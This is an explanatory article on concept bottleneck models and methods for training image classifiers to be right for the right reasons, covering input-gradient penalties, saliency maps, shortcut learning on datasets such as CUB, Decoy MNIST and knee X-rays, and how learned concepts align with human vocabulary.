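# Concept-level supervision and whether neural networks' concepts are right for the right reasons

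## How do concept-based neural networks work, and where do concept labels enter?

A neural network that classifies images normally computes its answer from the pixels through many intermediate numbers that have no names. A concept-based model first computes scores for a set of concepts, which are properties a person can name and recognise in the input, such as "red wing" in a photograph or "bone spur" in an X-ray. It then computes the answer from those scores.

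In 2009 researchers were already building concept-based models to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach by resizing one layer of a modern network to have one output per concept, then training those outputs to match labels that people had supplied. A model built this way is called a concept bottleneck model, or CBM. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on CBMs, of which two date from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Over 80% of the papers deal only with images, but the design has spread to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one, Steerling, that has more than a hundred thousand concepts.

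### One bird, from pixels to species

Many of the experiments use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues found the photographs through Flickr and describe the dataset in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph, mostly the colour, pattern or shape of a particular body part. They also marked the locations of 15 body parts.

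Later work rarely uses all 312 attributes. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs were labelled "black wing", every crow photograph received that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. These are class-level labels, so every training image of a species has the same 112, even if a branch hides the wing.

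Software crops and scales a photograph of a crow to 299 by 299 pixels, each with three colour values, so the input, x, is a list of about 268,000 numbers. The first half of the model is the concept extractor, g. In the CUB experiments of Koh and colleagues, g is Inception-v3, an image network already trained on a large set of general photographs. Its final layer gives 112 numbers, one per concept, and a standard function turns each into a probability. For the crow, the probability of "black wing" might be 0.97 and that of "red wing" 0.01.

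The second half is the label predictor, f, which here is a single linear layer. For each of the 200 species, it multiplies every concept score by a learned weight and adds up the results, then predicts the species with the highest total. If the weight from "black wing" to "crow" is large and positive, a high score for black wings raises the total for crow. The individual products show how much each concept contributed to a species' total.

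The whole model is therefore f(g(x)). It is called a "bottleneck" because the 112 scores are the only information f receives about the photograph. If the concepts leave out something that helps distinguish two species, either the model loses accuracy or the scores must encode the missing information in some other way.

### Three ways to train the two halves

Each training example for a CBM consists of an input x, its concept labels c and its correct answer y. After training, nobody needs to supply concept labels, because g predicts them. Training aims to reduce two measures of error, called losses. The concept loss compares the scores g(x) with the labels c, and the task loss compares the final answer with y. Koh and colleagues studied three ways of combining these losses, each summed over the training examples.

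| Method | Concept extractor g minimises | Label predictor f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | ConceptLoss(g(x), c) | TaskLoss(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | ConceptLoss(g(x), c) | TaskLoss(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | TaskLoss(f(g(x)), y) + λ · ConceptLoss(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, the concept extractor g learns only to match the concept labels, and the task loss does not affect it. The label predictor f is trained on the true concept labels, as if concept detection were perfect. The drawback is that at test time f receives g's imperfect estimates instead of the true labels it was trained on.

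Sequential training removes that mismatch by training f on the scores that g produces. The extractor g learns as before and then stays fixed, so the task loss still cannot change the concept scores. But f can adapt to their peculiarities. If g often confuses two shades of brown, f can learn to put less weight on the scores for those shades.

In joint training, the task loss updates the extractor along with the rest of the model, so a concept score can drift away from its label if that helps to predict the species. The number λ sets how much the concept labels count. As λ approaches zero, the labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 0.01 for the birds and 1 for a second dataset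 of knee X-rays.

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running study of knee osteoarthritis. It enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79, according to the *Osteoarthritis Initiative* page of NIAMS, the arthritis institute of the US National Institutes of Health. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which they reduced to four levels from 0 to 3. The ten concepts are signs that radiologists use to assign the grade: bone spurs at four places in the joint, hardened bone (sclerosis) at the same four places, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides.

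Unlike the bird labels, the OAI labels are instance-level, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels. But the labels are incomplete, because the study recorded most of these signs only for participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. Grade 2, on the original scale of 0 to 4, is the standard threshold for osteoarthritis on an X-ray.

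Predicting through concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it did on the birds. On the X-rays, the typical error (root mean square, on the scale from 0 to 3) was 0.44 for independent training and 0.42 for sequential and joint training, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network got the species wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint model 19.9%, and the independent and sequential models about 24%. The joint model, whose concepts the task loss can adjust, closed most of the gap between the other two concept models and the ordinary network.

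These figures measure task accuracy, which is how often or how closely the final answer is right. Concept accuracy measures the same thing for the concept scores. On the birds, only about 3% of concept predictions were wrong. That is a little less impressive than it looks, because only about one bird label in ten is positive, so a program that answered "absent" to every question would be wrong about 10% of the time. But the labels clearly helped, since about 9% of predictions were wrong when Koh and colleagues trained simple linear detectors to find the same concepts inside an ordinary network.

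### Correcting a concept

Because the answer depends on the concept scores, a person can correct a predicted score and recompute the answer without retraining the model. This is called an intervention. Knab and colleagues give the example of a model that names the room in a picture. It assigns a score of 0.8 to "bed" although the picture shows no bed. When a user sets the score to 0, the answer changes to "living room".

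An intervention changes a value inside the model, and its effect is not evidence about causes in the world. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Removing the swelling would not cure the patient, but correcting the model's mistaken score for swelling can still make its arthritis grade more accurate, because swelling is informative about the disease.

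The bottleneck allows corrections to the concepts to change the predicted species. A network can also predict concepts and species side by side, and one such network got the species wrong 16.2% of the time on the birds, a lower error rate than any CBM. But it does not use its concept predictions to predict the species, so correcting them does not change the predicted species.

To estimate the benefit, Koh and colleagues used the dataset's labels in place of a human expert's corrections. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related concepts together, because an expert who looks at a wing can judge everything about its colour at once. They had to correct several of these groups before accuracy rose much. They describe the bird results as optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and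 every bird of a species has the same attributes.

The training method also affected how much correcting the concepts helped. With all ten X-ray concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate of the three, which makes sense because its label predictor had learned from true values. Supplying the true concepts to a joint model with λ set too low made its answers slightly worse. Its scores no longer matched the labelled concepts well, so a correct value for "bone spur" was not the value its label predictor needed.

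### Models that find their own concepts

Labelling concepts is expensive, and some models do without it. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the part-prototype network, whose concepts are pieces of training images. To learn to classify birds, the network needs only a species label for each image, with no labels for wings, beaks or colours.

Such a network first turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of numbers describing the patch of image behind each cell. It also has a set of learned prototypes, ten per species in the bird experiments, each a list of numbers of the same length. For every prototype, the network measures the distance to each cell, converts short distances into high similarity scores, and keeps the highest score, which measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the image. In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a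 clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. A weighted sum of all the similarity scores gives the total for each species, much as in the label predictor of a CBM.

Training pulls prototypes towards patches from their own species and pushes them away from patches of other species. At intervals, a separate step replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training image of its species. This lets the network explain an answer by showing which part of the new photograph resembles which part of a training photograph.

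A part-prototype network cannot name the concept behind a match. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these models, points out that a match does not specify whether shape, colour or texture produced it, so a person has to look at the two patches and guess. A CBM is trained to score concepts that were named in advance, whereas a part-prototype network learns its scores first and a person then supplies a name for each, if one fits.

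People can still give feedback on concepts learned this way. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022), a user reviews the prototypes and chooses which ones the network should keep or forget. Concept-level supervision includes both human labels for which concepts are present and later human judgements of what a network has learned. Many recent CBMs take a middle way, with named concepts but no human labels for them. They rely instead on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text (*AnyBottle*, 2026).

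### Saliency maps and shortcuts

A score labelled "wing colour" might not depend on the wing. The usual way to check is with a saliency map, an image that highlights the regions a score depends on. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed one from the gradient, which measures how fast the score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Pixels with a large gradient appear bright. The paper applied the method to scores for whole classes, but it works equally well for a single concept score. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) traced a CBM's concepts back to the pixels and its final answers back to the concepts.

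Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular saliency methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor the data it learned from. A map that looks sensible is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked that the method responds to the model.

The reason to check is that networks often get the right answer from the wrong evidence. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass. A network that learns to detect grass will label most cow pictures correctly, and then fail on a cow on a beach. Grass is here a confound, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general, and "grass means cow" is a shortcut, a rule that exploits the confound. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, stress that ordinary testing does not reveal shortcuts, because the test images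 usually come from the same collection as the training images and have the same grass in them. (In causal analysis a confounder is a common cause of two things. Machine-learning papers often use the word for the misleading feature itself, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out.)

A shortcut can enter a concept-based model in two places. First, the concept extractor may detect a concept from the wrong evidence. In an example from Knab and colleagues, a score for "outdoors" responds to grass. Such a score lacks grounding, meaning that it does not depend on the evidence a person would use to recognise the concept. Second, the label predictor may give weight to a correctly detected concept that only happened to accompany the answer in training. High concept accuracy does not rule out the first problem. Koh and colleagues warn that a model that relies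 on a confound will still score well if the test images share it, so they ran a separate test in which they changed the backgrounds behind the birds.

### Two promises

CBMs are appealing mainly because they promise concepts that a person can read and correct. When the model gives "bone spur" a high score, a radiologist should be able to take it to mean that the model detected a bone spur. If the grade is wrong, she should be able to tell whether the error is in the concept scores or in how the model computed the grade from them. If she sees no bone spur, she should be able to lower the score and get a more accurate grade. Both reading and correcting depend on alignment, which means that the learned concept matches hers closely enough for the same name to apply to both. Without alignment, she would misread the score, and her correction could make the grade less accurate, as it did in the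 joint model when λ was too small.

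## What does "right for the right reasons" mean, and how can a network be trained for it?

Researchers judged neural networks by their reasons as well as their answers before CBMs existed. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem".

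A model can meet one of these conditions without the other. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) mentions AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Its strategies generalise, because they win, but they were outside traditional human knowledge of the game. A model can also use the same evidence as experts and fail to generalise. A network trained only on X-rays of standing patients might grade knees by the narrowing of the joint space, as a radiologist would. It may still fail on patients who are lying down, because a joint that bears no weight can look wider.

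Experts' knowledge matters because nobody can test a model under every condition in which it will be used. Where there are no test data, expert knowledge may be the only evidence about whether a rule will hold. People also seem to care about a model's reasons apart from its accuracy. In a study with 106 participants, Schramowski and colleagues found that wrong explanations reduced trust in a model even when its predictions were correct.

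### The asthma rule

Ross and colleagues motivate their method with a model that learned a dangerous rule about asthma. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a large project in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. (Ross and colleagues describe the task as predicting readmission, which is a separate case study in the same paper.) Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

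One of the other methods produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the rule's flaw, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care. The rule would have failed only when hospitals acted on it and sent such patients home. So "generalise" in the definition has to mean that a rule holds under the conditions in which people will use the model, not just on new cases from the same dataset.

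The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule too, and decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing that input, but they worried that the networks might contain similar rules that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on one of the same datasets. It learned the same asthma rule and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason.

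A doctor can correct the readable model by deleting or redrawing its asthma term. A neural network has no such term, so Ross and colleagues built the correction into training.

### The loss, term by term

For each training example, the method needs someone to mark the inputs that should not affect the answer. The marks form an annotation matrix A, with a row for each example and a column for each input. The entry Aₙᵢ is 1 if input i is irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises the sum of three terms.

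| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ | Low probability for the correct class |
| Right reasons | λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² | Sensitivity to inputs marked irrelevant |
| Regularisation | λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ² | Large weights |

Here ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. For each example, it adds about 0.1 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1. The third term is weight decay, a standard way to keep the network's weights θ small.

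The second term, which is new, takes the gradient of the summed log-probabilities with respect to each input, much as a saliency map does. Multiplying by A keeps only the gradients of inputs marked irrelevant, and squaring makes positive and negative gradients count alike. The term has no effect if A is all zeros, but if A is all ones, it trains the network to be less sensitive to every input, which can improve generalisation by itself.

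Ross and colleagues could instead have tried to enlarge the gradients of relevant inputs. They decided against this because even a relevant input should often have a small gradient when the model is far from changing its answer, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant input is zero. They also chose to penalise the use of marked inputs instead of deleting them from the data, because people's marks may be imprecise.

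Choosing the penalty weight λ₁ by accuracy on held-out examples, as researchers normally do, could favour a model that uses the shortcut, because those examples usually contain the same confound. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are roughly equal in size, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one outweighed the first term so heavily that the model's predictions were no better than chance.

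### What the penalty measures

A model with two inputs shows what the second term does and where it falls short. Input x₁ is genuine evidence, and x₂ is a confound that someone has marked as irrelevant. The model computes a logit, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and converts it to a probability p for the first of two classes and 1 − p for the second.

When the logit rises, log p changes at the rate 1 − p and log(1 − p) at the rate −p, so their sum changes at the rate 1 − 2p. Since the logit changes by w₂ for each unit of x₂, the gradient that the penalty uses is (1 − 2p)w₂. With w₂ = 2 and p = 0.9, this is −1.6, and its square adds 2.56λ₁ to the loss. At p = 0.5 the gradient is zero, however large w₂ is.

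The penalty disappears at p = 0.5, where the model's probability is most sensitive to the confound and a small change in x₂ can flip the answer. The probability changes with x₂ at the rate p(1 − p)w₂, which is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and only 0.18 when p = 0.9.

In this simple model the gap does little harm, because every example shares the same w₂. The penalty from confident predictions pushes w₂ towards zero, which also reduces the confound's influence on uncertain predictions. In a deep network the gradient can differ between inputs, so a small gradient on the marked training examples does not guarantee a small one elsewhere. The model can also reduce the penalty by becoming less confident without changing w₂. The first term discourages this, unless λ₁ is so large that the first term has little effect.

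Ross and colleagues call input gradients "first-order explanations" because gradients describe only the effect of a very small change to the input. Suppose a network responds to a hospital's stamp on an X-ray as soon as the stamp is visible, but does not respond more strongly as the stamp gets brighter. The gradient for a bright stamp is then zero, even though removing the stamp would change the network's answer.

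### Three tests with known rules

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on small networks with two hidden layers. Their Toy Color dataset contains two classes of 5 by 5 pixel images. In one class, the four corner pixels have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class neither is true, so either rule separates the classes equally well. With no pixels marked as irrelevant, the network learned the corner rule every time. It learned the top-row rule instead when the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant.

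The switch required marks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, although 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. At intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of the two rules. Marks could also reduce the data needed. When the researchers marked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. Both rules are correct in this dataset, so the test shows that marks can steer a network, but they would steer it just as well towards a bad rule.

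The Iris-Cancer dataset tests what happens when a rule learned in training stops working. Each of its 100 examples combines four measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements of a breast tumour, and either set helps predict the class. Over 350 random splits, the network averaged 92% accuracy on the test examples, but only 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test set. When they marked those measurements as irrelevant during training, the network was almost equally accurate with and without them.

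Decoy MNIST adds a grey square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square depends on the digit, from 255 (white) for a zero down to 30 (nearly black) for a nine. In the test images, the shade is random. On the original images, the same network had an accuracy of 98% in training and 96% in testing. With the squares, it scored 99.6% in training but 55% in testing. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought test accuracy back to the level for the original images.

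The researchers had added the confound to the last two datasets themselves, so they could mark it perfectly. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) objects that someone who already knows about a misleading correlation would do better to remove it from the data. It also argues that penalising wrong reasons does not necessarily teach right ones, since people cannot list every mistake a model might make. Blocking the one easy shortcut was enough in Decoy MNIST because the digit itself was the obvious alternative, but a real dataset may contain a second shortcut that nobody has marked.

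### Searching for other rules

Sometimes nobody knows which inputs to mark. For this case Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called find-another-explanation:

1. Train a network without marks.
2. For each training example, find the inputs with the largest gradients. The researchers often took those with at least 67% of the largest gradient, which usually selected 2–5% of the inputs.
3. Mark these inputs as irrelevant and train a new network.
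4. Add the new network's most important inputs to the marks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

This produces a series of networks that rely on different inputs, and an expert can choose among them. On Toy Color, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing because no third rule exists. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition was enough to recover the original accuracy, but some later networks began to use the grey squares again. On Iris-Cancer, later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy.

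The procedure steers each network away from whatever the earlier ones used, but it does not identify the right rule. If the first network was right for the right reasons, the second may be worse. The researchers could see which network was best because they had test data without the confound. A user without such data would have to rely on the expert's judgement.

### Changing what the penalty acts on

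The confounds in Iris-Cancer and Decoy MNIST occupied their own columns or pixels. A digit's colour is harder to mark because it occupies the same pixels as its shape. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested this case on ColorMNIST, in which each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are inverted in testing. An ordinary network got only 0.2% of the test images right, and the penalty of Ross and colleagues did not help. Rieger and colleagues' new method, CDEP, reached 31.0%, which is better than the 10% expected from guessing but still poor.

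CDEP divides the network's score for each class into the contribution of a chosen group of inputs and that of everything else. It then penalises the difference between the group's contribution and a target set by a person, such as zero for an irrelevant group. For the coloured digits, the researchers penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. The network could still use the shape information in combinations of pixels.

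They also tested a confound that was already present in medical data. In a public collection of skin images, about half the pictures of benign lesions show a colourful patch, and none of the pictures of cancer do. On test images without patches, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.87, CDEP 0.89 and the earlier penalty 0.75. The earlier penalty may have done poorly partly because memory limits restricted the settings the researchers could try. Leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.88, which supports the objection that removing a known confound can work about as well as penalising it.

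Rieger and colleagues stress that the person who trains the model decides what counts as a right reason, and that wrong or biased guidance will produce a wrong or biased model. The right choice is not always obvious. In data on whether defendants reoffend, an ordinary network wrongly flagged 47% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network reduced the rate for black defendants only to 44%. Using CDEP to make the network give race more importance reduced that rate to 39% without lowering accuracy. This suggests that marking race as irrelevant might not have been the fairest choice.

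Schramowski and colleagues changed the penalty by applying it to the network's last convolutional layer, where each value describes a larger patch of the image than a pixel does. They also changed how experts give feedback, through a framework called explanatory interactive learning. An expert sees the model's predictions with explanations and corrects either or both before the model trains again.

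The main test used images of sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungus. A network that received many wavelengths of light for each pixel reached 99% accuracy, but it recognised infected samples largely from the gel under the leaf. A plant biologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason. After training with the penalty, the network relied on the leaf, often on the diseased spots, and its accuracy was 95%. When the researchers replaced the background with the average colour of the whole image, the original network's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected network scored 82%. The penalty worked less well on ordinary colour images, where no setting made the network ignore the background completely.

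The same paper tests a simpler correction, adding copies of each training image with the irrelevant part randomised and the label unchanged. On a version of Decoy MNIST with pictures of clothing, one such copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. This works with any model, including those without gradients.

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, argue that an input gradient treats the trained model as fixed. They combined the gradient with a measure based on influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would alter the model. On test images of leaves with the background scrambled, their model scored 62%, compared with 54% for a model trained with the earlier penalty and 50% for an ordinary network. With the leaf scrambled, their model scored 51%, while the ordinary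 network scored 70% from the background alone.

Their results on photographs of horses and dogs are less clear. Many of the horse photographs carry a source tag in one corner, which the researchers marked as irrelevant. When they scrambled the marked area, the new method raised accuracy from 71% to 84%. But when they scrambled everything else, it still scored 76%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network and 65% for the earlier penalty. Shao and colleagues say this second figure should be low if a model is right for the right reasons. Their model had become better at using the animal, but apparently it could still use the tag.

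All these penalties mainly train a network to ignore parts of its input. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, 2020) also trains it on what should matter. It uses pairs of nearly identical examples with different answers, such as a film review and a copy edited to reverse its verdict. Training aligns the network's gradient with the difference between the two inputs, because that difference is what should change the answer. Only the gradient's direction matters, so nobody has to decide how large it should be, which was one of the difficulties that deterred Ross and colleagues from enlarging relevant gradients. On a test of questions about images, adding such pairs as ordinary training data gave 46.0% accuracy, and aligning the gradients as well raised it slightly, to 46.8%.

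### Do better saliency maps mean better generalisation?

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) initially assumed that a correction could be judged by whether it moved the saliency map to the right place, but their results led them to doubt this.

They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart or pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the heart data, 90% of the sick patients in training came from one collection and most of the healthy ones from another, and the researchers reversed this pattern for testing. They did the same in the pneumonia data with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They compared several methods that use masks, which outline the region that should matter. "Shuffled background" scrambles the pixels outside the mask during training. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal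 responses to the full image and to the shuffled one. GradMask is a gradient penalty similar to that of Ross and colleagues. Overlap is the area shared by the saliency map and the mask, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
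| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its saliency maps matched the mask slightly less well than before. GradMask had the best maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. On the heart data, shuffling the background gave the highest AUC without improving the maps. Better maps went with better generalisation on a set of simple artificial images, but the researchers found no such link in the X-rays. Some corrections also lowered the AUC when there was no confound to remove. For example, ActDiff reduced it from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia.

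These results could mean that the networks generalised by using evidence outside the mask, or that the maps failed to show what the networks used. Viviano and colleagues also computed maps with two other methods and again found no reliable link, so a flaw in one type of map is probably not the cause. A confound can also lie inside the mask. If two hospitals expose their X-rays differently, for example, the lungs will differ as much as the shoulders. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and extreme changes between training and testing.

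Doubts about masks remain in more recent work. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) points out that even an accurate mask may not match the evidence a network uses. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) found that the quality of a network's explanations depends on the design and strength of the explanation penalty, and that choosing the strength involves a trade-off.

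Other researchers have moved away from saliency maps. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) introduces CFKD, which generates altered images to reveal a model's shortcuts and then adds such images to the training data. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues.) *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared CFKD and other corrections on small datasets with severe confounds. Methods that used explanations generally did better than those that did not. But many of the methods require labels marking which images contain the confound. Some also had almost nothing to learn from once the network fitted its few training examples nearly perfectly.

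Penalties that use no information about the confound can suppress real causes of the answer. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies a CBM with unnamed features added to its known concepts. Some of these features are real causes that nobody has labelled, and others are shortcuts, such as the background colour behind a seabird. One common penalty, L1, favours models that use few features, so if a real cause and a shortcut always occur together, it may keep the shortcut and drop the cause. Another, L2, shrinks the weight on the shortcut but can shrink the weights on the real causes too.

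### From pixels to concepts

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their marks are hard to specify when individual inputs, such as pixels, mean nothing to people. An annotator can outline a grey square in a corner, but she cannot outline colour. Shao and colleagues likewise say that their method cannot take feedback such as "color is not relevant for this classification".

A saliency map has the same limitation. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) gives the example of a ColorMNIST zero in the colour that all the nines had in training. The network classifies it as a nine, and the saliency map correctly highlights the digit but does not show that the network used its colour instead of its shape.

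Concepts give people something more meaningful to mark. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, an expert could mark "black wing" as irrelevant to a species with one entry out of 112, instead of choosing among about 268,000 pixel values. This helps only if the score called "black wing" really measures whether the wing is black. The chain rule of calculus separates the two issues. If cⱼ is the score for concept j and s is the model's total for a species, the effect of a pixel value xᵢ on that total is

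∂s/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂s/∂cⱼ) · (∂cⱼ/∂xᵢ).

The first factor measures how much the species total depends on the concept, and the second measures how much the concept score depends on the pixel. A penalty on pixels restricts only the sum of their products. Suppose the score for "black wing" responds strongly to the branch behind the bird, but the label predictor gives that concept almost no weight. The product and the penalty are then both small, even though the score still misleads anyone who reads it.

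The two factors correspond to the two places where a shortcut can enter a concept-based model. To be right for the right reasons, the model's concept scores must depend on the right evidence, and its answer must depend on the right concepts. Stammer and colleagues make a similar division, with separate feedback for the part of their model that detects concepts and the part that reasons from them. The pneumonia models met the first requirement, since the patients' records stated who had asthma, but failed the second because they treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

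## Why do concepts learned from data differ from what people mean by them?

A model can grade knees correctly even if its "bone spur" score does not measure what a radiologist means by a bone spur, because quite different concepts can lead to the same grades. The radiologist has to define what counts as a match before she can tell whether the model's concepts match hers.

### Turning one knob at a time

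*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) bases its definition on three sets of variables. The generative factors are the features of the world that produce an image. The machine's representation is the set of scores a model computes from that image. The person's vocabulary is the set of concepts she recognises in the image and can name.

The concepts people use to describe an image can differ from the factors that produced it. Most people can easily see that an apple is red but could not describe the biological processes that make it look ripe. A colour-blind observer may miss a difference in wavelength that helped to produce the image. A model could therefore recover the true causes of an image and still produce scores that its user cannot name.

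The test for a match is called name transfer. In a thought experiment, a person has one knob for each of her concepts and a display of the model's scores. When she turns the knob for wing length, the bird's wings grow while the rest of the picture stays the same. If she can see which score responds and follow how it changes, she can call that score "wing length".

The formal definition describes when this works. Let hᵢ be the value of the person's concept i, and mⱼ the value of the model's score j. The scores are aligned with her concepts if each one has the form

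mⱼ = μⱼ(h_π(j), nⱼ),

where π(j) is the human concept that score j matches, nⱼ is independent random noise, and μⱼ is a function that turns the concept's value into a score. Each of her concepts needs at least one matching score, and two conditions must hold:

- Score j depends on one human concept only. While h_π(j) stays fixed, mⱼ does not change, whatever happens to the other concepts.
- Score j changes monotonically with that concept. If h′ > h, then the average of μⱼ(h′, nⱼ) over the noise is greater than the average of μⱼ(h, nⱼ) for every such pair of values, or it is smaller for every such pair.

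Four invented scores for wing length show what the conditions allow.

| Score | Short wings | Medium wings | Long wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D, on a dark bird | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| D, on a pale bird | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Scores A and B meet both conditions, although B's scale is reversed. Score D fails the first condition because the bird's colour also affects it, so a value of 0.6 or 0.7 could mean medium wings on a pale bird or long wings on a dark one. Leakage, where a score carries information about something other than its named concept, is the same kind of failure.

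Score C depends only on wing length, so it meets the first condition, but it rises and then falls as wing length increases. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each learned variable depends on at most one factor, and many have treated this as a route to interpretable concepts. Marconato, Passerini and Teso prove that disentanglement is equivalent to the first condition alone. A disentangled score could therefore put wing lengths in any order, or give short and long wings the same number. A person who changed the wing length would then be unable to predict how the score would change.

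Real concepts often affect one another. Heating metal changes its colour, so turning the knob for temperature also moves the one for colour. The definition requires the model's scores to show the same effect. It also allows a model to mix concepts that belong together, such as the two coordinates of an object's position, if a person can still predict the result. Only a user study can show whether people can do this.

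### Whose vocabulary?

Whether a concept is interpretable depends on who is interpreting it. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", meaning within the layer of cells that lines an organ, to understand a model's diagnosis, but the word means nothing to the patient. The same score can therefore be aligned with the doctor's vocabulary but not the patient's.

Learned concepts can also differ from what people mean because the labellers understood the words differently. The online workers who labelled the CUB photographs may not have used a word the way an ornithologist does. Marconato, Passerini and Teso warn that labels from a public collection can have familiar names but mean something the user doesn't expect. They suggest training the model on general labels first, then adjusting it with a smaller set of labels from the person who will use it.

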